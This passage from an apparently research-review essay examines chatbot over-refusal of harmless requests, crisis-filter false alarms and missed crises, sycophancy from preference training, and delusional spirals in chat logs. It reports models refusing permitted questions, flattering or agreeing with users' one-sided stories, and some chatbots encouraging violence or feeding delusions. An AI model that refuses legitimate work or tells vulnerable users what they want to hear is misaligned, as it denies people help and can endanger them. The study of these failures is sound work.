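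Even the scoring of refusals can have this problem. A simple program that searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" counted GPT-4 as refusing 13.2% of XSTest's safe questions, while human annotators counted 8.4%, even including partial refusals. The program mistook a helpful reply about disposing of a dead hamster for a refusal because it began by saying sorry for the loss.

But a fixed reaction to words can't explain all the refusals in the audio test. When Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background sounds, all 12 models refused less often, although the spoken words stayed the same. Three models also refused less often when a prompt told them to analyse the background and the request, then infer the user's intent, before answering. GPT-Audio's refusals fell from 43.0% to 18.0%, MiMo-V2-Omni's from 43.2% to 20.6%, and those of a small version of Gemini 3 from 31.2% to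 5.2%. The models had apparently missed the background or failed to use it. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of prompting may also weaken refusals of harmful requests.

The speaker's tone of voice had no consistent effect across models. Qwen3-Omni refused clips with a fearful voice less often (45.5%) than clips with a neutral one (49.8%).

### Suspicion inside the model

Internal activations give mixed evidence on whether models mistake harmless requests for malicious ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate 100 ordinary requests from 100 malicious ones in three small models. They then applied the probes to 100 harmless OR-Bench prompts of the kind that models often refuse, and the probes mostly grouped these with the malicious requests. But when they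 translated Llama 3's activations into the words those activations made more likely, the harmless OR-Bench prompts produced both "sure" and "unfortunately".

The probes may have detected alarming vocabulary rather than suspicion. The ordinary requests came from a general collection of instructions, so they probably contained few alarming words. A probe could separate them from the malicious requests by vocabulary alone, and would then misclassify harmless requests that mention killing or stealing. Ruling this out would require a training set that also includes harmless requests with alarming words.

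A second problem is that Zhang and colleagues' probes may have detected the coming refusal instead of a judgement about the request, because they used activations from the end of the input. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. According to their online summary, activations at the last token of the request (a token is a word or part of one) clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the whole input, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

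Zhao and colleagues also tested the distinction between harmfulness and refusal by changing the model's activations. They gave the model harmless requests and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" It normally answered "No". Shifting its activations in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly". Shifting them in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at "No", although the same shift tends to make a model refuse an ordinary request. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless.

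Even this question is only about harm, not intent, and a well-meaning person can ask for something dangerous. None of these studies asked the model how likely it was that the person behind a refused request meant harm, so the most direct evidence on whether models infer malice is still missing.

### Refusing despite a correct reading

Some replies show that the model understood the request. When asked how to kill a person in the video game Call of Duty, Llama 2 declined to advise on harming anyone "whether in a video game or in real life". With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games, though Röttger and colleagues report that it mostly recognised the context. In other replies, the model refused to promote harmful ways of "killing time" at an airport and then listed pleasant ways to pass the time there.

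The effect of system prompts also suggests caution plays a part. Removing Llama 2's original prompt reduced its full refusals of safe questions from 38% to 14%, and adding a safety prompt to Mistral 7B raised its refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. These prompts contain no information about the person asking, so they shouldn't change the model's estimate of how likely that person is to be malicious. They could still lead the model to expect more malicious users, but a lower threshold for refusing is the simpler explanation.

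Qi and colleagues found that prompts stressing safety also made Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless requests. In one refusal, "Sure" was still among the five most likely first words. They take this as a sign that the model recognises a helpful alternative but fails to choose it. The evidence is weak because "Sure" had a probability of only 0.41%, compared with 60.8% for "I", which usually leads to "I cannot".

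A refusal can sound like an accusation, whatever caused it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how 16 models refused 200 harmful prompts. Most of the models usually gave ethical reasons, which blame the user, instead of citing their own rules or limits. If a model refuses a harmless request this way, a programmer asking about a frozen program will reasonably feel accused. But the wording may just be a habit from training, so it doesn't show that the model suspected the programmer.

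### Training models to separate lookalikes

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain how training on harmful requests spreads refusals to harmless ones. Each training step that makes a model more likely to refuse one request also changes its response to others, roughly in proportion to their similarity:

change in the probability of refusing request B ∝ similarity between B and the harmful training request A

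Training a model on a harmful request strongly affects its output for harmless lookalikes, and vice versa. For example, Lu and colleagues include a harmless question about how to "eliminate jobs at my company" and a harmful counterpart about "terminating people I don't like". Ordinary safety training left this link almost unchanged, so the model learned to refuse both kinds of request. This can happen without the model inferring malice, though the link might exist partly because the model represents the two requests' purposes as similar.

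Their remedy is to add a stage of contrastive training before the safety training, using 250 safe XSTest questions and 500 harmful requests. This stage pulls together the model's internal representations of requests from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups, with the most easily confused pairs pushed hardest. The model then goes through standard safety training on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies among 20,000 ordinary examples.

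The table compares standard safety training with and without the extra stage. OR-Bench is a fairer test here than XSTest, because the contrastive training used XSTest's questions.

| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered: standard | With contrastive stage | Harmful prompts handled safely: standard | With contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
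| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The smallest model improved on both measures. The other two became much more helpful but handled slightly fewer harmful requests safely. Simply adding the harmless lookalikes to the standard training data worked less well. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate of answering from 34% to 53% and left Llama 3's at 59%.

Suppose Llama 3 receives 10,000 alarming-sounding requests, of which 500 (an invented proportion) are harmful. At the rates in the table, the contrastive stage would reduce refusals of the 9,500 harmless requests from 3,895 to 1,425, but increase unsafe replies to the harmful ones from 35 to 45. Whether 2,470 fewer refusals justify ten more unsafe replies depends on what the ten people who receive those replies could do with them.

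Llama 3's accuracy on a set of elementary science questions also fell from 45% to 39%, and a model acting as judge preferred its answers to those of the standard version only 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues tested only small models, so these losses might be greater or smaller in larger models.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines that favour reading requests charitably. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the first version, from 2024, OpenAI told them to assume the best intentions of users and developers. The October 2026 version is based on faithfulness to human intent and normally treats people's instructions as the best guide to what they value, within limits that OpenAI sets.

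Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the faults of an overcautious model. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the best response across all of them. Claude should therefore refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a thousand could use the answer to harm others, and grant some low-risk requests even if most senders have bad intentions. A model that follows this guidance may refuse a student's innocent question about a dangerous pathogen even when it correctly judges that the student is almost certainly harmless.

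## Everyday distress answered as a crisis, and crises that are missed

Someone who types "so tired of everything tonight" at one in the morning may want a little sympathy, but a chatbot may ask whether they are safe and give them a helpline number. In *They Infer What You Meant*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon complains that models answer raw late-night remarks with such a "wellness check". If the model thought the writer was probably in danger, it over-attributed a dramatic motive. But, as with over-refusal, we can't tell from the reply alone what the model inferred. Some people who write such things are in danger, so a fair assessment must also count the crises that chatbots miss.

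### What the sender wants and what the model replies

Kwon tested whether models fail to infer what a sender wants, or infer it but don't act on it. The test used 60 pairs of messages with identical endings, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one message of each pair, the sender first showed they wanted recognition, for example by saying they were proud of what they had made. In the other, the sender first asked for criticism.

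Kwon then trained probes on the models' activations from just before the reply began. The probes learned from seven wordings of each wish and classified an eighth correctly every time in all six models, which were small and open. A classifier based only on which words appeared did no better than chance, so the probes weren't relying on repeated vocabulary.

The replies were much less consistent. A model honoured the wish for recognition if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback. The last column of the table shows the results after Kwon steered the models by adding to their activations the direction that separates the two wishes.

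| Model | Honoured by default | Honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The three models that often offered unwanted feedback carried the same clear signal about the sender's wish as the three that rarely did, so the problem seems to lie in how a model turns that signal into a reply. The success of steering is weaker evidence for this, because steering pushes the model towards an answer the experimenter already knows. Steering also made the two smaller Qwen models withhold feedback from people who had asked for it, and Qwen2.5 3B's rate of giving requested feedback fell from 77% to 7%.

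Telling Qwen2.5 3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised its score from 65% to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the sender was looking for lowered the score to 45%, apparently because it led the model to offer more help.

These experiments mainly concern unsolicited feedback, not crisis replies. Kwon's closest match to the late-night remark was a smaller test in which people wanted either to vent or to have a problem solved. When people wanted to vent, Qwen2.5 3B responded as wanted 70% of the time and Llama 88%. But the unwanted reply was a solution, and Kwon did not count wellness checks. A model could also infer with certainty that someone wants sympathy and still overestimate the chance that they are suicidal, since a suicidal person may want sympathy too. Testing this would require a probe for danger.

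### Why most alarms are false when crises are rare

Studies of crisis filters, which scan messages for signs of danger, count both false alarms and missed crises. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (October 2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a filter from the health company Verily, where most of them work. They compared it with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA, which also look for many other kinds of harmful content.

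They used two sets of messages. Verily's own set had 1,800 messages, all written by language models. Half involved a crisis such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis or abuse. The other set had 794 messages from an NVIDIA collection on suicide and self-harm, and half of those also involved a crisis. Two clinicians labelled each message.

| Filter | Verily set: crises missed (of 900) | Verily set: false alarms (of 900) | NVIDIA set: crises missed (of 397) | NVIDIA set: false alarms (of 397) |
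|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 9 | 7 | 7 | 56 |
| OpenAI | 523 | 1 | 47 | 40 |
| NVIDIA | 217 | 220 | 37 | 45 |

OpenAI's filter raised only one false alarm on the Verily set but missed more than half of the crises, partly because it doesn't cover some of the set's categories, such as neglect. NVIDIA's results on its own set may overstate how well its filter works, because the company used some of those messages to train it.

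The Verily filter's false-alarm rate was 0.8% on its own set and 14.1% on NVIDIA's. Differences between the harmless messages in the two sets probably explain much of the gap. Those in the Verily set were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to tell from a crisis. Those in the NVIDIA set came from a collection about suicide and self-harm, so they were presumably harder to distinguish from one.

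Crises are much rarer in ordinary use than in these test sets. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, therefore depends on the base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Sensitivity is the share of crises that the filter catches. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages come from people in crisis. At the rates measured on its own set, the Verily filter catches 99 of them and raises 79 false alarms among the other 9,900 messages, so its precision is 56%. At the rates measured on the NVIDIA set, it catches 98 and raises about 1,396 false alarms, so its precision is 7%.

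Nelson and colleagues calculated precision for base rates from 0.5% to 5%. The same formula gives the 0.1% row in the table below, and the 50% row shows the results on the original test sets.

| Share of messages from people in crisis | Precision at the rates from the Verily set | Precision at the rates from the NVIDIA set |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 87% |
| 5% | 87% | 27% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 1% | 56% | 7% |
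| 0.5% | 38% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.7% |

The filter's error rates are the same in every row of a column, and only the number of people who are not in crisis changes. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will raise many false alarms, so they recommend that people review the alerts.

Acting on a filter's alarms can be reasonable rather than melodramatic, even when most of them are false. In the goodbye-message example, checking was worthwhile whenever the probability of a crisis exceeded about 2%. An alarm that is right 7% of the time meets that threshold and justifies a gentle question, although about 14 of every 15 people asked don't need it. At the NVIDIA rates, alarms stop being worth acting on when fewer than about three messages in 1,000 come from people in crisis.

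### Hyperbole, idiom and euphemism

None of these figures shows how chatbots respond to everyday exaggeration such as "this spreadsheet makes me want to die". The harmless messages in the Verily set don't include any, and Nelson and colleagues don't report separate results for jokes or idioms in the NVIDIA set. XSTest includes figures of speech, but it counts refusals, so a model can pass by answering a question fully and then adding an unnecessary helpline number.

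A suitable test would pair exaggerated remarks with sincere ones in similar words and count the wellness checks each received. Some phrases would also need context. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026), a study of mental health chatbots, gives "I want to sleep forever" as an example of a euphemism for suicide that chatbots should recognise, but the exhausted parent of a newborn could type the same words. Training a chatbot on the euphemism without the ordinary use would improve its score on missed crises but lead to more unneeded wellness checks.

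Developers' own tests are similarly incomplete. Anthropic reports that its Claude 4.5 models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, on topics such as prevention research, but this figure doesn't measure how often the models showed unnecessary concern.

Some unnecessary crisis responses are deliberate. On Claude.ai, a separate classifier scans conversations and triggers a banner that directs people to crisis support. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so a novelist may see the banner even if Claude has understood the request correctly.

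The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, published in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), has a similar rule. When someone asks about suicide for research or information, Claude should answer and then add that the topic is sensitive and that it can help the person find support. The stated reason is "an abundance of caution". A student who gets this note might well feel misread, but it comes from a rule that applies to everyone who asks such questions, not from an inference about the student.

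### Crises that chatbots miss or handle badly

Chatbots are better at recognising a crisis when users state it directly than when they hint at it. Chandra and colleagues gave 50 direct crisis messages to three open mental health chatbots, which offered appropriate resources in 85% to 92% of cases. The researchers then had another model play patients who revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns, for instance by wondering whether anyone would notice if they were gone. All three chatbots missed an escalating crisis in at least some of these conversations.

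In one example, the patient says that everyone would be better off without them. The chatbot replies that feeling like a burden is painful and that it's "understandable to feel that way". By the twelfth turn the patient sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot is still offering sympathy without asking about suicide or suggesting help.

Chandra and colleagues used a search algorithm to steer the conversations towards failure, so their 15 missed crises show that the problem exists but not how common it is. They also used a language model to score the conversations, and 82% of the missed crises it flagged in a sample labelled by people were real.

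In Judd, Vaz and colleagues' *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open general-purpose model. Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt, one at a time. After every reply, they recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, suggested help and invited the client to keep talking. They rated 829 replies in all.

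The model almost always showed empathy and encouraged clients to seek help, but it named a specific service only 41% of the time. Whether it named the risk depended heavily on the risk factor. The estimated probability that it did so in the first turn was 85% when a client mentioned past self-harm without suicidal intent, but 27% when a client mentioned past suicidal thoughts. This pattern would be surprising if the model favored the most dramatic reading.

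As clients revealed more, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk but less likely to invite them to keep talking. For a client who mentioned past self-harm, the estimated probability of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first turn to 0.8% in the seventh. Judd and colleagues worry that clients would feel dismissed just as they became more open. They tested only one model, less capable than the leading models of the time, so other models' rates may differ.

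In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested newer chatbots through their public interfaces between May and July 2026. In 960 conversations of 20 turns each, a language model played six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were actively planning suicide. GPT-5.4 judged whether the chatbot had recognised the risk, and it also counted harmful behaviours, such as minimising the problem, agreeing with hopeless beliefs or describing methods.

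| Product | Risk fully recognised: suicidal thoughts | Risk fully recognised: planning | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% | 83% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 62–88% | 17–28% | 85–93% |

A chatbot can correctly identify the most dramatic motive and still respond badly. Grok recognised the risk in every conversation about suicidal thoughts, yet 65% of those conversations contained at least five harmful behaviours. Across the four general-purpose chatbots, recognition correlated only weakly with safer replies (about 0.17). The companion apps Character.AI and Replika often responded sympathetically to people with suicidal thoughts but rarely directed them to crisis services.

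In these results, "recognised" means recognised in the reply, because the judge saw nothing else. If a model represented the danger internally but didn't mention it, the judge would count the crisis as missed. In some misses, the model may therefore have registered the danger but failed to act on it, the reverse of the late-night complaint. The judge, GPT-5.4, also comes from the same company as one of the tested models and might have favoured that model.

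Liao and colleagues included no harmless conversations, so a chatbot that treated every user as suicidal would have scored perfectly on recognition.

Anthropic checks for overreactions in its tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, where a good reply offers resources without being overbearing. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. On single messages with a clear risk, all three scored at least 97%. The published figures don't separate overreactions from missed crises, so it's unclear which error makes long conversations harder.

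### The long-conversation reminder

In 2025, some Claude users objected to an instruction, repeated in long conversations, for the model to watch for signs of mental illness. Much of the instruction's history is public because Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In an earlier version of *System Prompts*, the prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included an instruction to care about people's wellbeing but did not mention mania or psychosis.

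In a later version of Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the prompt for Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, has a new paragraph on what Claude should do if it notices signs that someone may unknowingly be experiencing mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. Claude should avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs, share its concerns openly and perhaps suggest talking to a professional. It should also stay alert for "escalating detachment from reality even if the conversation begins with seemingly harmless thinking".

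According to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Claude may forget its instructions in long conversations, so Anthropic may add reminders to the end of the user's message. Claude is meant to follow these reminders where they are relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

These prompts don't contain the reminder's text, but Fitzgerald quotes parts of it in *The Long Conversation Problem*. The quoted parts match passages in the Opus 4.1 prompt and include instructions to Claude to skip flattery, examine theories critically, give honest feedback and watch for the same symptoms. So the reminder, as quoted, repeated existing instructions and contained no new evidence about the user.

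Fitzgerald has several objections:

- Users could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning, so people in the middle of ordinary work saw an instruction to look for psychosis in them.
- The reminder appeared because a conversation was long, whatever it was about.
- Claude's tone changed from friendly to critical and distant. One user complained that every long conversation turned into a discussion of the reminders.

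Fitzgerald relies on a few users' reports and personal experience, and doesn't count how often Claude wrongly suggested that someone was unwell. The article also says the reminder treats long conversations as inherently suspicious, but in the quoted text, the instruction about symptoms applies only if Claude notices signs of them. Even so, repeating a list of symptoms could make a model more likely to find them. Kwon's vague instruction made one small model's replies worse, so general advice to pay attention to the user may backfire.

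The first argument for the reminder is the number of people at risk. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, and reports that another study found comparable rates of severe risk to users' grip on reality in conversations with Claude. At OpenAI's rate, 100 million weekly users would include 70,000 such people. Documented cases include people with no psychiatric history, so a chatbot can't rely on users to disclose a diagnosis. Delusional conversations can also develop gradually, which is a reason to repeat the instruction later in the conversation. Opus 4.1's much lower score in long conversations about suicide suggests that such conversations need extra safeguards, though Anthropic ran that test without a system prompt.

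But the same estimate implies that a long conversation is weak evidence of psychosis or mania. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people with signs of either condition have conversations long enough to trigger the reminder, compared with 7% of everyone else. Of 10,000 users, seven have such signs, and about five of them would trigger the reminder, along with about 700 other users. Over 99% of the people who trigger it would therefore have no signs of either condition. The instruction is reasonable only if Claude waits for real signs, as the wording requires.

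Anthropic worded the January 2026 prompt for Opus 4.5 more carefully. It left out the phrase about seemingly harmless thinking, specified that reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as detachment from reality, and said that the reminder exists to help Claude remember its instructions.

The same prompt tells Claude not to ask safety assessment questions when it suspects a crisis, but to express its concern directly and offer resources. This would spare the tired late-night writer unnecessary questions, but may not be best for someone in danger. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples of a good reply, the chatbot asked about the person's immediate intentions before giving local crisis contacts.

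## Sycophancy: taking up or enlarging the user's dramatic story

A chatbot that sends a helpline number to someone who is just tired has overreacted, but chatbots can also agree too readily. Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If someone writes "my boss is out to get me" and the chatbot agrees, it may have inferred that the boss is hostile, or it may only be giving the kind of answer people tend to like.

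### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots on human approval roughly as follows:

1. The chatbot writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. People choose the reply they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score.
4. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies with high scores.

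Nothing in these steps checks whether the boss is really hostile. In the standard version, the reward model's scores fit this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

A mild preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit in a chatbot. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of the time people prefer a reply that agrees about the boss to one that questions the claim. The agreeing reply then scores higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The last step of training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. If this training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by exp(0.41 ÷ β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, and a chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees 98% of the time.

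Raters do seem to favour sycophantic replies. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. In that study, both people and the models trained on their choices often preferred a sycophantic reply to a truthful correction, and even a weakly expressed belief could push a chatbot towards agreement. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the preference data developers use for training rewards sycophantic replies.

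This kind of training is only indirectly connected to dramatic motives. A sycophantic chatbot behaves as if the user wants approval, which is a mundane motive and often a correct guess. Any drama comes from the user's story. If the user had written "my boss probably just forgot", the chatbot would have agreed with that too.

### One side of a quarrel

Most people who ask for advice about a quarrel tell only their own side. Cheng and colleagues collected 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their test, ELEPHANT, measures how much a reply protects the user's self-image.

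| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, not changes to the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 of these posts, the top comment blamed the writer. The models cleared the writer in 42% of these cases on average, with rates from 18% to 65%.

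The models were clearly more accommodating than people, but this doesn't show that they took a worse view of the other party. The assumption a model accepts may be mundane, and a model can tell users they did nothing wrong without blaming anyone else. One user asked how to stop overthinking when people don't text back. A person suggested remembering the times you couldn't reply and assuming that your friends are in the same situation, which gives the friends a mundane motive. GPT-4o called the anxiety understandable and offered reassurance. Another user wrote that a boyfriend had started vaping and that everything he said felt like a lie. Here the person took the darker view and advised ending the relationship, while GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help.

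GPT-4o could be generous about the user's motives. One Reddit user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o praised the "intention to clean up". Models similarly attributed too much virtue to Dr Bauer, the whistleblower described earlier.

The comparison with people may also exaggerate the models' sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a newer test, objects that ELEPHANT counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings as a sign of sycophancy, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. In one of its experiments, replies written to be as cold as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most failed the new test's check for appropriate acknowledgement of feelings. The 76% figure for comfort therefore partly measures warmth. This objection applies less to the Reddit result because that result depends on the verdict.

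Choi and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on 300 romantic relationship problems. They wrote each problem as a statement, a conditional, a question and a command, then rewrote all four versions to presuppose that the user was right. The grammatical form made no systematic difference. Presupposing that the user was right had a stronger effect. After the follow-up question "Are you sure?", this effect grew, and both models also became more likely to accept the user's assumptions. The scores for accepting assumptions are unreliable, though, because the scoring models often disagreed with human raters.

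None of these studies recorded what motives the models gave the absent boss, friend or partner. The nearest measurement comes from Wu and Shi, who added a sentence to the story saying that Dr Bauer reported his colleague because he wanted to harm him. They used a scale where 0 is the level for texts that state the opposite motive and 1 is the level for texts that state this one. Gemma's rating of the wish to harm rose to between 0.52 and 1.02, and the probe reading of its internal activations rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. So Gemma apparently treated the motive as true internally as well as repeating it. That is reasonable when the narrator of a test story states a fact, but someone complaining about a boss is one party to a dispute and may be wrong.

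A hint had much less effect on the ratings. When the added sentence only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment, the rating of the wish to harm rose by 0.20 and the probe reading by 0.24. Yet in the free-text test described earlier, a similar hint made Gemma name a hostile motive in more than half of its completions. The two tests used different stories, but one possible explanation for the contrast is that a short completion usually names only one or two motives, so a modest change in how likely each motive seems can change which one the model names. Free-text answers may therefore exaggerate how far a one-sided story changes a model's view of the absent person.

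### Enlarging the user's importance

A chatbot can also cast the user as a genius, a prophet or the maker of a historic discovery. The fullest evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of people whose conversations became delusional. The study covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm. Where the model was known, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5.

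The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. A message counted as showing a code if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes. On 560 test items, Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time.

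One code covers claims that the user or the user's ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance. Gemini applied it to 37.5% of chatbot messages, averaged over the participants. One user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Another believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein.

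The 37.5% figure is probably much too high. A majority of human raters confirmed only four of the 13 test messages that Gemini flagged for grand significance. If the same proportion held throughout, the true rate would be about 12%, but 13 messages are too few for a precise correction, and the raters often disagreed about this code. By contrast, a majority confirmed 13 of the 14 messages flagged for chatbots claiming or implying sentience, a code that applied to 21.2% of chatbot messages.

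In some logs, the chatbot treats the user as important and also attributes dramatic motives to other people. One user brought the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that cast doubt on its sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress. It attributed a conspiracy to people who were not in the conversation to explain themselves.

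Moore and colleagues also examined whether conversations went on longer after certain messages. For each code they fitted this equation:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (share of the conversation completed) + error

The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long (exp(β₁) > 2) when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 1.5 times as long when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The code for grand significance was also among the seven with the strongest positive links to remaining length.

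Grand claims may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also draw more grand claims from the chatbot. The equation also doesn't adjust for differences between participants. If some people had both longer conversations and grander topics, the link would appear even if the claims had no effect.

### Replies to violent thoughts

Participants expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, all of which two researchers checked by hand. According to Moore and colleagues, the chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently a mix-up of the two figures. In one example, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge if he still wanted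 to.

Even the one-third figure is uncertain, because only two participants sent five or more of the violent messages. Human raters also confirmed only three of the ten test messages that Gemini had flagged as encouraging violence, so the true rate could be much lower.

In these replies, the chatbot wrongly accepted the story that made revenge seem justified. The replies are dangerous, but they don't show over-attribution, because the users had stated their violent wishes openly.

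The 19 participants also provide little evidence about ordinary users. Many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others had appeared in the press. The researchers studied only conversation logs that showed signs of delusion. A fair estimate of how often chatbots inflate people's importance would need a random sample of users, including those who ask about recipes and spreadsheets.

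### Agreeing with the user or with itself

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs to ask who kept the delusions going. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. The higher rate for chatbots doesn't show that they started the delusions, so Mehta and colleagues modelled how each delusional message changed the odds of later ones.

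In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, but this effect fades as the conversation continues. A delusional message from the user initially added 5.68 to the log-odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion, but this effect halved in less than half a turn. A delusional message from the chatbot added only 1.25 to the log-odds for its own later messages, but this effect took 2.5 turns to halve. After five turns, the chatbot's effect on itself was still about 0.32, while the user's effect was almost gone.

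The lasting effects also accumulated. On average, the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The user's earlier messages raised those odds by only about 27%. The chatbot also influenced the user, and a statistical model that omitted this influence fit the logs significantly worse.

If this is right, mirroring the user can start a delusional exchange, but the chatbot's consistency with its own previous replies does more to sustain it. This consistency need not favour dramatic interpretations, since a chatbot that had called the user's idea an ordinary hobby might stick to that too. The evidence is only correlational. A delusional topic can last for many messages without each one causing the next. The model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike.

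### The same conversation given to five models

Giving several models the same conversation history can separate a chatbot's contribution from the user's. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (April 2026), Nicholls and colleagues used a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Five models received the whole conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a new message from Lee. He asked about his special powers in some of these messages and proposed cutting off his family or stopping his medication in others.

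Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help. The table shows averages over all three lengths of history.

| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Already risky with no history (1.65) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
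| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

The same conversation history made GPT-4o and Gemini more dangerous but made Claude and GPT-5.2 more careful, so long delusional conversations don't inevitably draw a chatbot into the delusion. Claude often stopped the exchange and urged Lee to contact other people. It also said it had helped build the delusion, although the earlier replies came from GPT-5 Instant.

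The raters scored accepting Lee's beliefs separately from adding new delusional content. Adding content is better evidence of a bias toward drama, because the user didn't supply it. GPT-4o scored higher for accepting Lee's beliefs (2.13) than for adding to them (1.44). Grok scored high on both (2.49 and 2.08), and Gemini scored 2.67 on each when given the full history. GPT-5.2 added almost nothing (0.05).

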